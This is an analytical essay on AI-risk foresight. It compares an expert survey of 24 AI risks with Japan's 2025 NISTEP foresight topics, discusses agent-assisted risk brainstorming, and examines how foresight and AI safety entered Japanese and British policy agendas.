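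Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030. With precautions, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Misalignment fell by about eight points to 9%, and no risk fell below 5%.

These figures are very high, and there are good reasons to doubt them as forecasts. The experts specialise in AI risk, some of them volunteered, and each rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as expert belief, not real-world frequencies, and acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

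The probabilities also depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count, as would a pandemic that killed 50 million people. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Adding the 24 probabilities together would also be a mistake, because one event could count under several risks.

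The study is more useful for showing which questions a Delphi survey can include. The experts also rated who was responsible for dealing with each risk, and mostly named governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI, but they didn't judge which remedies would work.

Even in this study, one risk did not fit the format. The welfare of AI systems was on the list, but the harm scale covered only people, their institutions and their surroundings. Experts had to adapt the human rights column to rate it, and many found this confusing. Saeri and colleagues therefore left the risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

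### An audit of Japan's 2025 topics

The audit below compares the 24 risks defined in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* with the AI topics from Japan's 2025 survey that Kishimoto and Tomizawa list by short label. They count 44 topics, but their labels assign only 43 to that year. The missing topic is probably about space medicine or signs of natural disasters, so leaving it out wouldn't affect the result. The audit also includes the intrusion topic from Koiwai's list, whose score uses a different scale. In all, it covers about a twentieth of the survey.

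A match is "direct" if the label describes the risk or a remedy for it. It is "partial" if the topic covers one aspect or one application, or if the connection depends on a generous reading.

| Risk | Closest 2025 topic (importance) | Match | Reason or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Preventing the spread of disinformation (85) | Direct | Doesn't cover surveillance |
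| Lack of transparency | AI that can explain its judgements (76) | Direct | |
| False or misleading information | Preventing the spread of disinformation (85) | Partial | The risk is about unintended falsehoods |
| AI security vulnerabilities | Preventing intrusion (1.85) | Partial | Protects systems that may contain AI |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Preventing intrusion (1.85) | Partial | Doesn't cover weapons |
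| Loss of human agency | Social consensus between people and AI (79) | Partial | Depends on what the consensus includes |
| Governance failure | Social consensus between people and AI (79) | Partial | The 2019 version included legislation |
| Inequality and worse jobs | New jobs and half the working hours (86) | Partial | Describes the opposite of the risk |
| Environmental harm | AI that uses far less power (81) | Partial | Electricity only |
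| AI pursuing its own goals | Response to AI that surpasses humans (78) | Partial | Doesn't mention goals |
| Dangerous capabilities | Response to AI that surpasses humans (78) | Partial | Doesn't mention capabilities |
| Lack of robustness | Drone whose AI pilot avoids crashes (70) | Partial | One application |
| Loss of privacy | None found | None | The 2019 list had privacy topics without "AI" |
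| Centralisation of power | None found | None | The 2019 list had a topic on a few global platforms |
| Overreliance | None found | None | The 2025 scenarios cover dependence |
| Devaluation of human effort | None found | None | The 2025 scenarios cover lost creativity |
| AI welfare | None found | None | NISTEP's general report proposes gauging AI's well-being |
| Loss of consensus reality | None found | None | |
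| Discrimination | None found | None | |
| Unequal performance across groups | None found | None | |
| Toxic content | None found | None | |
| Fraud and manipulation | None found | None | |
| Competitive dynamics | None found | None | |
| Multi-agent risks | None found | None | |

Two risks have a direct match, ten have a partial match and twelve have none. A stricter reader would reject the topics on AI that surpasses humans and on social consensus as too vague, which removes two partial matches each. They might also reject the topic on jobs because it describes a hope, which would leave seven risks with any match.

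A more generous count would include the five risks with a possible match in the 2019 list or elsewhere in the 2025 exercise. It might also treat the disinformation topic as covering the risk to consensus reality, meaning a shared picture of the facts. The audit doesn't, because that risk concerns false content tailored to one person, which can do harm without spreading. Counted generously, 18 of the 24 risks have some match, so any total of the risks Japan "missed" would depend more on the auditor's judgement than on the survey.

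On both readings, none of the five most severe risks in the MIT–Queensland study has a direct match, and competitive dynamics has no match at all. Experts in the survey assess Japan's international position on every topic, so they can record that Japan is behind in general-purpose AI. But no AI topic covers whether trying to catch up could make the technology less safe.

The seven risks without a match or a lead may be true omissions. But a topic on identity checks could easily cover fraud without using the word "AI", and so could a topic on discrimination in the new field on social problems. Someone would have to read the other 790 or so topics to find out.

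### Agents for breadth, experts for judgement

AI could help panels that struggle to think of harms. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents listed the consequences of four products: a chatbot companion, a talking toy that teaches children science, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. Chatbot companions are widely used, while the assisted-dying app is only a concept.

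The agents followed a workshop method called the Futures Wheel. Participants write a development in the middle of a page, ask what would happen next, and then ask the same about each answer. In the third round, they look for effects on society as a whole. For example, one topic in Japan's survey is a personal AI for every individual (63). People might ask their AI about symptoms before calling a doctor, so family doctors would see fewer patients and some practices would close. If a faulty update then gave millions of people the same bad advice, too few doctors would remain to correct it. A panel could use this method to list the risks of a technology it hopes for without changing how it defines a topic.

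Each run used six agents, all based on the small language model GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers gave every agent a different attitude, from alarmed to enthusiastic, because in a pilot without attitudes more than 90% of the final consequences were risks rather than benefits. They ran the process 30 times for each product. The agents produced 86 to 110 consequences per product, which the researchers condensed into 27 to 47 distinct risks. Experts later rated 103 risks in total, but the lists for the four products would contain at least 108, so the researchers presumably filtered them again.

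For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople used the same wheel, some of them with AI help, and came up with 89 risks. A panel of 170 specialists then rated the agents' risks, and another 120 rated the human participants' risks. Seven senior figures ranked 85 of the agents' risks and added 19 that the agents' long list had left out.

The agents found more risks that could spread through society. For one product, only 24% of the risks from human participants were of this kind. But raters judged the experts' risks more likely, and laypeople raised more emotional concerns. Fröhling and colleagues therefore suggest using agents to widen the list and having people judge it. This seems sensible for a national survey, where adding a candidate is easy but every extra topic takes up experts' time.

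The ratings can't show which of the predicted harms will happen. Different specialists rated the two sets, so some of the gap may come from the raters. All four products offer personal support, and the method might do worse on power grids or weapons.

The agents also overlooked environmental effects, which were almost entirely absent from the output of all three language models the researchers tried. This may be partly because a talking toy doesn't bring electricity generation to mind. Yet the experts in the MIT–Queensland study put environmental harm among the five risks most likely to be catastrophic even with precautions. The number of distinct risks stopped growing after about 20 runs, which a hurried official could mistake for a sign that the list was complete, when it showed only that further runs of the same model added nothing new.

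### What an exercise may leave out

No foresight exercise can cover everything. In the MIT–Queensland study, an expert who rated all 24 risks would have had to divide up 100 points 48 times and give another 672 ratings, for seven groups of people and 14 sectors of the economy. Saeri and colleagues kept the categories broad for this reason. Their entry for weapons and cyberattacks covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal with an ordinary chatbot, which call for very different defences. Splitting the entry would have made the results more useful, but it would also have lengthened the questionnaire, and some experts would probably have given up.

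Another defence is that speculative dangers can crowd out harms that people already suffer. This can happen when risks are ranked by expected deaths. A 0.1% chance of a million deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, as many as a harm that is certain to kill 1,000 people. If the 0.1% is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the expected toll could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, and the ranking can depend on the guess.

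Saeri and colleagues' results show a hint of this effect. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth on the severity scale, which gives catastrophes the most weight. A ministry that set its priorities by severity alone would give little attention to people who trust a chatbot with a medical emergency, although this can already happen with current AI.

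In Japan's AI topics, however, the gaps are mostly among present harms. One of the 836 topics covers a response to AI that surpasses humans, but the audit found none that matched discrimination, toxic content or fraud. A single topic can't have crowded out the others. More likely, the panels were looking for achievements whose dates they could forecast, and a response to superhuman AI sounds more like an achievement than hiring software that no longer rejects women.

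Organisers can best defend an exercise's limits by publishing them. NISTEP did so for wars and disasters in 2019. It could do the same for AI with a single page listing the risks its panels discussed and left out, the reason for each, and the public body that studies it instead. An entry might read "Fraud using cloned voices: left to the police, because the technology already exists." If the police replied that they had no such study, NISTEP would learn of the gap before sending out the survey.

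## What foresight does to the policy agenda

Leaving a risk out of a foresight survey does harm only if officials would have acted on it had the survey included it. That depends on how the results reach decision-makers. Officials normally brief a minister or an expert committee, whose staff write discussion papers. The cabinet then adopts a plan that draws on many such papers, ministries request money under the plan, and parliament passes a law if new powers or duties are needed. People shorten the material at every stage, so a survey of 836 topics can end up as one slide in a committee paper and not appear in the plan at all.

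Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems get decision-makers' attention and others don't. Political scientists and sociologists explain it in several ways, which lead to different expectations about what happens when foresight leaves out a risk.

### Three theories of agenda-setting

In the late 1970s, the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US federal government about health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams in policymaking that run largely independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials notice through statistics, complaints or disasters. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists refine for years, often before anyone wants them. The political stream includes elections, changes of minister and the national mood. A decision on a subject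 is most likely when someone joins all three during a "policy window", a short period in which action is possible. After a train crash, for example, an engineer may be able to persuade a minister to adopt the braking system she designed ten years earlier.

Kingdon found that politicians and other prominent figures did most to set the agenda, while less visible specialists, such as researchers and civil servants, had more influence over the options considered. Foresight experts belong to the second group. If he is right, ministers can still notice a risk after an accident even if a foresight survey omitted it, but they may have no good remedy ready and adopt whatever is available.

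Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz were more interested in problems that never reach a decision. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), they argued that people exercise power by winning arguments and also by preventing them. In their example, a professor resolves to attack a policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, perhaps because he fears seeming disloyal or expects to be alone, so the minutes would show no disagreement. Their theory suggests that a risk is missing from the agenda because discussing it would make somebody influential lose money or authority, and that a researcher who asked around would find people who had tried to raise it or had given up.

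In 1971, Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana to answer critics who said nobody can study a decision that didn't happen. East Chicago passed an air pollution law in 1949, while Gary, which a single company dominated, waited until 1962. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation for power had discouraged people from raising the subject, even though the company did little lobbying.

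Harro van Lente and other sociologists of expectations study how predictions affect the people who hear them. The usual example is the chip industry. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and companies came to use his prediction as a timetable. Each firm expected its rivals to overtake it if it planned for slower progress, so they all spent what was needed to stay on schedule. A prediction can therefore attract the money and effort that make it come true. Similarly, leaving a safeguard out of a forecast could delay the safeguard even if nobody opposes it, because funders and students prefer technologies that seem to be on their way. But a frightening prediction can also attract money for work on avoiding the predicted outcome.

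### From Japan's survey to the Basic Plan

NISTEP designs its survey mainly to inform the Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan, the government's five-year plan for research. According to NISTEP, Yumiko Kajiwara chaired the survey's main committee while she was a member of the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which prepares the plan. The prime minister asked the council for a new plan on 23 December 2024, and an expert panel met the next day to start work. The minutes list a member named Kajiwara, almost certainly the same person, so at least one person who discussed the plan knew the survey well.

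On 28 October 2025, the science ministry also presented NISTEP's survey in slides to a working group that was choosing priority technologies for the plan. The ministry argued that the survey and the reports of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which funds research, would help the government identify strategically important fields. The ministry oversees both NISTEP and JST, so it had its own reasons to praise their work. The slides describe the survey's method, its 4,761 second-round respondents and the vision of 2050 that came out of the wider exercise. They include a warning that a Delphi survey can obscure minority opinions. But their text doesn't give the score or date of any topic, so the working group would have had to look up what the experts thought about AI.

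A member who did look up the results might have struggled to use them. In the 2024 questionnaire, NISTEP limited experts to three priorities for the technical stage and three for the social stage, whereas in 2019 they could choose any number. An expert who chose ethics now had to leave out something else, perhaps funding or training. The law option covered the "abolition, strengthening or creation" of rules, so a high score for it wouldn't show whether experts wanted more rules or fewer.

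The working group completed its summary on 27 November 2025, and the cabinet adopted the plan on 27 March 2026. NISTEP had published its Delphi results ten months earlier, in time for the drafters to use them. NISTEP's general report came out only three weeks before the cabinet's decision, but the ministry's October slides had already introduced the report's idea of living alongside AI and robots.

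The Basic Plan, which covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030, cites NISTEP in its footnotes for statistics on scientific papers and company innovation, but never for the foresight survey. It even cites a study of citations published by the NISTEP centre that runs the survey. The drafters may still have used the survey, since people often use a source without citing it, so any influence has to be found by comparing the contents of the plan and the survey.

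The cabinet selected 17 broad fields of emerging and basic technology. The five topics that experts had rated most important in the survey all fit within them: recycling of battery materials under resources and energy, three topics on floods and weather under disaster prevention, and intrusion into control systems under cybersecurity. This match is weak evidence that the survey influenced the selection, because the other fields range from ships and farming to defence and space, and almost any important technology would fit somewhere on the list.

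A better test is the shorter list of six fields that the cabinet chose from the 17 as national strategic technologies: AI and advanced robots, quantum technology, semiconductors, biotechnology, fusion energy, and space. None of the five top survey topics belongs mainly to any of these. Companies that do research in the six fields are to get a separate tax credit, and the government promises continuous support until the plan ends. The selection criteria were future growth or social benefit, technical promise, and Japan's strength or potential in the field. An unsolved safety problem with no obvious market would do badly on most of these criteria, even if experts agreed that it was urgent.

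The plan does mention AI risks. In a passage on the "light and shadow" of technology, the cabinet lists changes in employment, leaks of personal data, invasions of privacy, inequality, and ethical and legal problems, and calls for ways to govern them. In the chapter on science, it proposes research to make large AI models more transparent and reliable, and in the chapter on diplomacy, it promises to spread "trustworthy AI" abroad. But the plan doesn't mention loss of control or misalignment. Its numerical target for AI is to move Japan from tenth to fifth among leading countries, ranked by the share of each country's papers that deal with AI. Officials will be able to check by 2030 whether Japan met that target, but the plan gives them no comparable measure of safety.

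The plan soon affected how ministries presented their own work. In July 2026, the agriculture ministry's (農林水産省) research strategy, *農林水産研究イノベーション戦略 2026* (2026), pointed out that farm engineering was now an emerging field and that plant breeding came under a strategic one. A ministry has a better case for funding when it can connect its projects to the plan, but it can't use that argument for work on a risk the plan leaves out.

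The communications ministry used the survey more directly. In a 2026 meeting paper, it reprinted four pages of slides from NISTEP's general report as background on the outlook for technology. The next page is a Cabinet Office slide about technology's "light and shadow", which the ministry had already shown at an earlier meeting. The officials took their account of technical progress from NISTEP and their overview of benefits and harms from the Cabinet Office. A survey can leave out a risk without much consequence if its readers routinely look elsewhere for risks.

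Japanese ministries have no proper system for assessing their science policies in advance, a stage at which officials might have to look for risks. IFENG (2025), the think tank that analysed how many of NISTEP's old forecasts came true, notes that Japan has built up procedures for evaluating research funding programmes afterwards. If ministries also had a system for advance assessment, assessors could ask which dangers a proposal for AI robots had overlooked, and it would matter less whether the survey had covered them.

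### How AI safety reached Japanese policy

Japan's government took up AI safety while its foresight survey was still under way. The order of events rules out some kinds of influence:

| Date | Survey and Basic Plan | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | | Japan starts the Hiroshima AI Process, G7 talks on rules for advanced AI |
| February 2024 | | The government opens an AI safety institute |
| June 2024 | NISTEP opens the survey | The science ministry's white paper includes a section on AI safety |
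| September 2024 | NISTEP closes the second round | |
| December 2024 | The expert panel begins work on the plan | |
| February 2025 | | The cabinet sends an AI bill to parliament |
| May 2025 | NISTEP publishes the Delphi results | Parliament passes the bill |
| October 2025 | The science ministry presents the survey to the working group | |
| March 2026 | The cabinet adopts the plan | |

The 2024–25 survey can't have prompted the institute's creation, because the institute opened before experts began answering the survey. The results were also published too late to influence the AI bill. There is no evidence that the drafters saw early figures, though they may have. The 2019 survey was available throughout and included a topic on consensus between people and machines, but it contained little about testing advanced models.

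Risks faced fewer obstacles on the other routes to the policy agenda. JST proposed research on making AI systems safe and reliable in December 2018, two months before NISTEP opened its 2019 survey. JST's *人工知能研究の新潮流 2025* (2025), a review of trends in AI research, lists dealing with AI risks as one of three main trends, alongside improving AI's performance and applying it in other fields. According to the review, researchers first worried about opaque decisions, bias, vulnerability and fakes, and governments responded with ethical principles. Generative AI then made misuse much easier, and the emphasis moved from principles to threats.

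JST could describe this change without dating each danger or measuring Japan's lead, because it was reviewing what researchers were already working on. It still makes the usual economic argument, presenting trustworthy AI as something Japan could become good at. This fits the sociology of expectations well, since a worry about unreliable machines becomes a promise of reliable ones, which a funder can support. The argument works best for risks whose solution a company could sell, and is less help with dangers that call for not building a system at all.

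*How AI will transform Science, Technology and Innovation*, the 2024 white paper from Japan's science ministry (MEXT), has a section on measures and research to ensure AI safety. It comes between sections on computing and data for AI models and on training people, so safety appears as a normal part of a national AI programme.

Events abroad probably did more than either document to start the safety institute. ChatGPT became popular in Japan in early 2023, and Japan chaired the G7 that year, so the government had to prepare a position on advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced safety institutes that autumn. Japan's prime minister announced one in December, and it opened two months later. This is close to what Kingdon would expect, since a new product made the problem visible, the G7 gave politicians a reason to act, and foreign governments supplied a ready-made solution.

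Japan's AI law, which Nakayama (中山, 2025) examines in *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題*, followed in 2025 and took full effect on 1 September. It has 28 articles and mainly aims to promote AI research and use. Companies have a duty to make efforts and to cooperate with the government. The government can study problems and advise companies, but the law sets no penalties. An upper house committee attached a resolution asking the government to consider regulation in proportion to risk if existing laws can't deal with new dangers, and to avoid making excessive demands on companies.

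Nakayama criticises the law for leaving it unclear who is liable when an AI product injures someone. He also warns that companies may innovate less if they can't tell what is legal. This warning is somewhat surprising for a law without penalties, but a hospital that buys an AI system will still want to know who pays if it harms a patient. The law put AI risk on parliament's agenda without settling how much anyone must do about it. A foresight exercise could help settle that, for example by estimating when AI agents will be common enough to need new liability rules.

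### The British sequence in 2023

Britain is the most promising place to look for foresight that led to a safety policy, because the two came so close together. In the last week of October 2023, the government published its discussion paper on frontier AI and GO-Science's companion paper on risks. Within about a day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI safety institute in a speech. He warned that AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most extreme case, humanity could lose control of it.

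Earlier events make the influence look much smaller. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and in June he announced an international summit on AI safety. By late September, officials had said the summit would focus on misuse and loss of control. The risk papers appeared a month later, a week before the summit opened. The new institute then grew out of the taskforce, which already had money and staff.

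GO-Science therefore can't have caused the summit it was writing for, but it may well have influenced what ministers understood by loss of control and how they explained it to the public. Officials see drafts, so this influence could have begun before October. The scenarios for 2030 were still unpublished then, so they could inform people inside government but could not create public demand for a policy.

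The British team had a great advantage in timing over Japan's NISTEP. It was writing for a particular meeting, on a subject the prime minister had already chosen, so it could expect people to read the result. NISTEP runs its survey every five years, whatever ministers are discussing. That independence is also useful, because a team that writes only about subjects ministers have chosen is unlikely to bring a new one to their attention.

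The British government was already worried about advanced AI when it paid for both the foresight papers and the institute. That worry may be a simpler explanation for why the papers match British policy so closely, and why they cover loss of control, which the institute also studies. If so, policy might have been much the same without the papers.

### Did the survey's omissions matter?

A rough test is to compare individual risks in Japan's survey and in the plan that followed it. This table uses the audit of the 2025 survey's AI topics, together with its topic on intrusion:

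| Risk | In the 2025 survey | In the Basic Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into control systems | Yes, among the five most important topics | Yes, as network security |
| Opaque AI decisions | Yes, as explainable AI | Yes, as research on transparency |
| Disinformation | Yes, with an importance of 85 | No |
| Loss of control | At most implied, in the topic on AI that surpasses humans | No |
| Invasion of privacy | None found among the AI topics | Yes, as a "shadow" of technology |
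| Discrimination by AI | None found among the AI topics | No |

Four of the six risks fit the claim that what a survey leaves out is also missing from policy, but disinformation and privacy don't. Disinformation scored high in the survey but didn't get into the plan. Privacy got in without an AI topic of its own, probably because Japan has had a data protection law for two decades and officials now consider privacy without a survey. Six risks are far too few for a statistical conclusion, and a topic outside the AI list may cover privacy. But the two exceptions are enough to show that a place in the survey was neither necessary nor sufficient for a place in the plan.

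The treatment of employment also suggests that the survey does not control the policy agenda. By 2025 the survey had replaced its topic on people out of work with a hopeful one, but in 2026 the cabinet's plan still listed changes in employment among technology's harms.

Perhaps hardly anybody in government reads foresight closely. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in technology policy as piecemeal. NISTEP is a small institute, with 43 posts and a budget of about 950 million yen in 2024. The Cabinet Office also had other sources, including a 200-page final report from the Mitsubishi Research Institute (三菱総合研究所, 2026), which it had commissioned to do research and analysis for the new plan. The working group's slides support this explanation up to a point, since they present the survey as a sign that the ministry had consulted many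 experts and include little about what the experts answered. But the communications ministry reprinted NISTEP's slides, which suggests it expected some readers to look at them.

Shocks and lobbying could also affect policy more than any survey does. ChatGPT was released before nearly every Japanese and British safety measure described here, which makes it a much more plausible cause than a survey. The effect of lobbying is harder to judge. Sunak met the heads of AI companies, so they had access to him, but it is unclear whether the meeting changed his mind. Some of them were publicly warning about extreme risks at the time, so their influence could have put safety on the agenda as easily as kept it off.

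Europe offers a clearer example of politics prevailing over expert advice. In mid-2024, Ojanen and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi, a kind of survey meant to bring out disagreements, with 29 specialists in AI policy, including staff of the European Commission and Parliament. Although the panel agreed that whether the EU's AI rules lasted would depend mostly on implementation and enforcement, the Commission proposed the following year to loosen its digital rules. Ojanen and colleagues attribute this to growing geopolitical competition, and write that leading AI companies often use talk of a race to argue against oversight. The panel was small, with only two respondents from industry in the first round and one in the second, and the Commission may never have seen its answers.

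Japan's cabinet chose the six fields on its list of strategic technologies by criteria much like NISTEP's survey questions on importance and competitiveness. A common cause best explains this similarity. People who want research to produce growth will design both the survey and the plan around such criteria, and safety problems will do poorly in both even if neither influenced the other.

National security may have been just as strong a shared concern. The minutes of a December 2025 meeting of the plan's expert panel record one member, Ueyama, saying that the new plan changed the basic framework of science policy by repositioning it around national security. He wanted security to be the plan's first pillar. It became the third of six, but the plan was the first to call for research with both civilian and military uses. Jiji Press' *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (2026)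 links this to other countries' military use of advanced technology. A government with that worry will want to catch up in AI, regardless of what the experts it surveys think about explainable systems.

Bachrach and Baratz's theory has the least support in the Japanese case. No known record shows a panel member proposing a topic on loss of control and being refused, or keeping quiet for fear of refusal. The survey's definition of a topic excludes some dangers, but NISTEP publishes that definition and nobody obviously benefits from it. The closure of the American unit that wrote *Global Trends* would fit the theory better if there were evidence that officials objected to a particular risk in its draft.

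### Evidence that could settle the question

Drafts would provide the most direct evidence. The government invited public comments before it adopted the Basic Plan. One comment in the published summary was about a sentence in the draft warning that weak research could lead to national decline "in the long term". The commenter argued that the effect could appear within a few years to a little over a decade. The final plan has the sentence without the words "in the long term".

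The officials may have cut the phrase for some other reason. But they cut it after the comment, and the change matches the commenter's argument, which is better evidence of influence than a general resemblance between the survey and the plan. A researcher could look for the same pattern with survey topics. If an early draft left out explainable AI, and the next draft included it in NISTEP's wording after an official had circulated the survey's results, the survey would be the likely source. A passage written before anyone had seen the results would probably have come from somewhere else.

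Each rival explanation would produce different evidence. If few people read foresight, the drafters would be unable to name any of its AI topics in an interview, and the plan would be the same whichever topics NISTEP had included. If shocks matter more, safety measures would cluster after accidents and new products and would not change when a survey came out. Lobbying should show up in meeting records and in passages that match a company's submission. A common cause would be harder to detect, because the survey and the plan would resemble each other even if neither had drawn on the other. Researchers would need a case in which only the survey changed, for example because NISTEP reworded its definition of a topic to include dangers while ministers' priorities stayed the same.

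NISTEP could create such a case by recruiting 40 teams of officials who are writing research proposals. It would give all of them the survey's AI results, and give 20 teams chosen at random an extra page on risks the survey had missed. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had received the page would then count the proposals with a safeguard against one of those risks.

Suppose eight of the 20 teams with the page included a safeguard, compared with two of the 20 without it. If the page made no difference, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. NISTEP would therefore want to repeat the experiment or recruit more teams before drawing a firm conclusion. It would also have to check whether the safeguards stayed in the budget, because the finance ministry could remove them.
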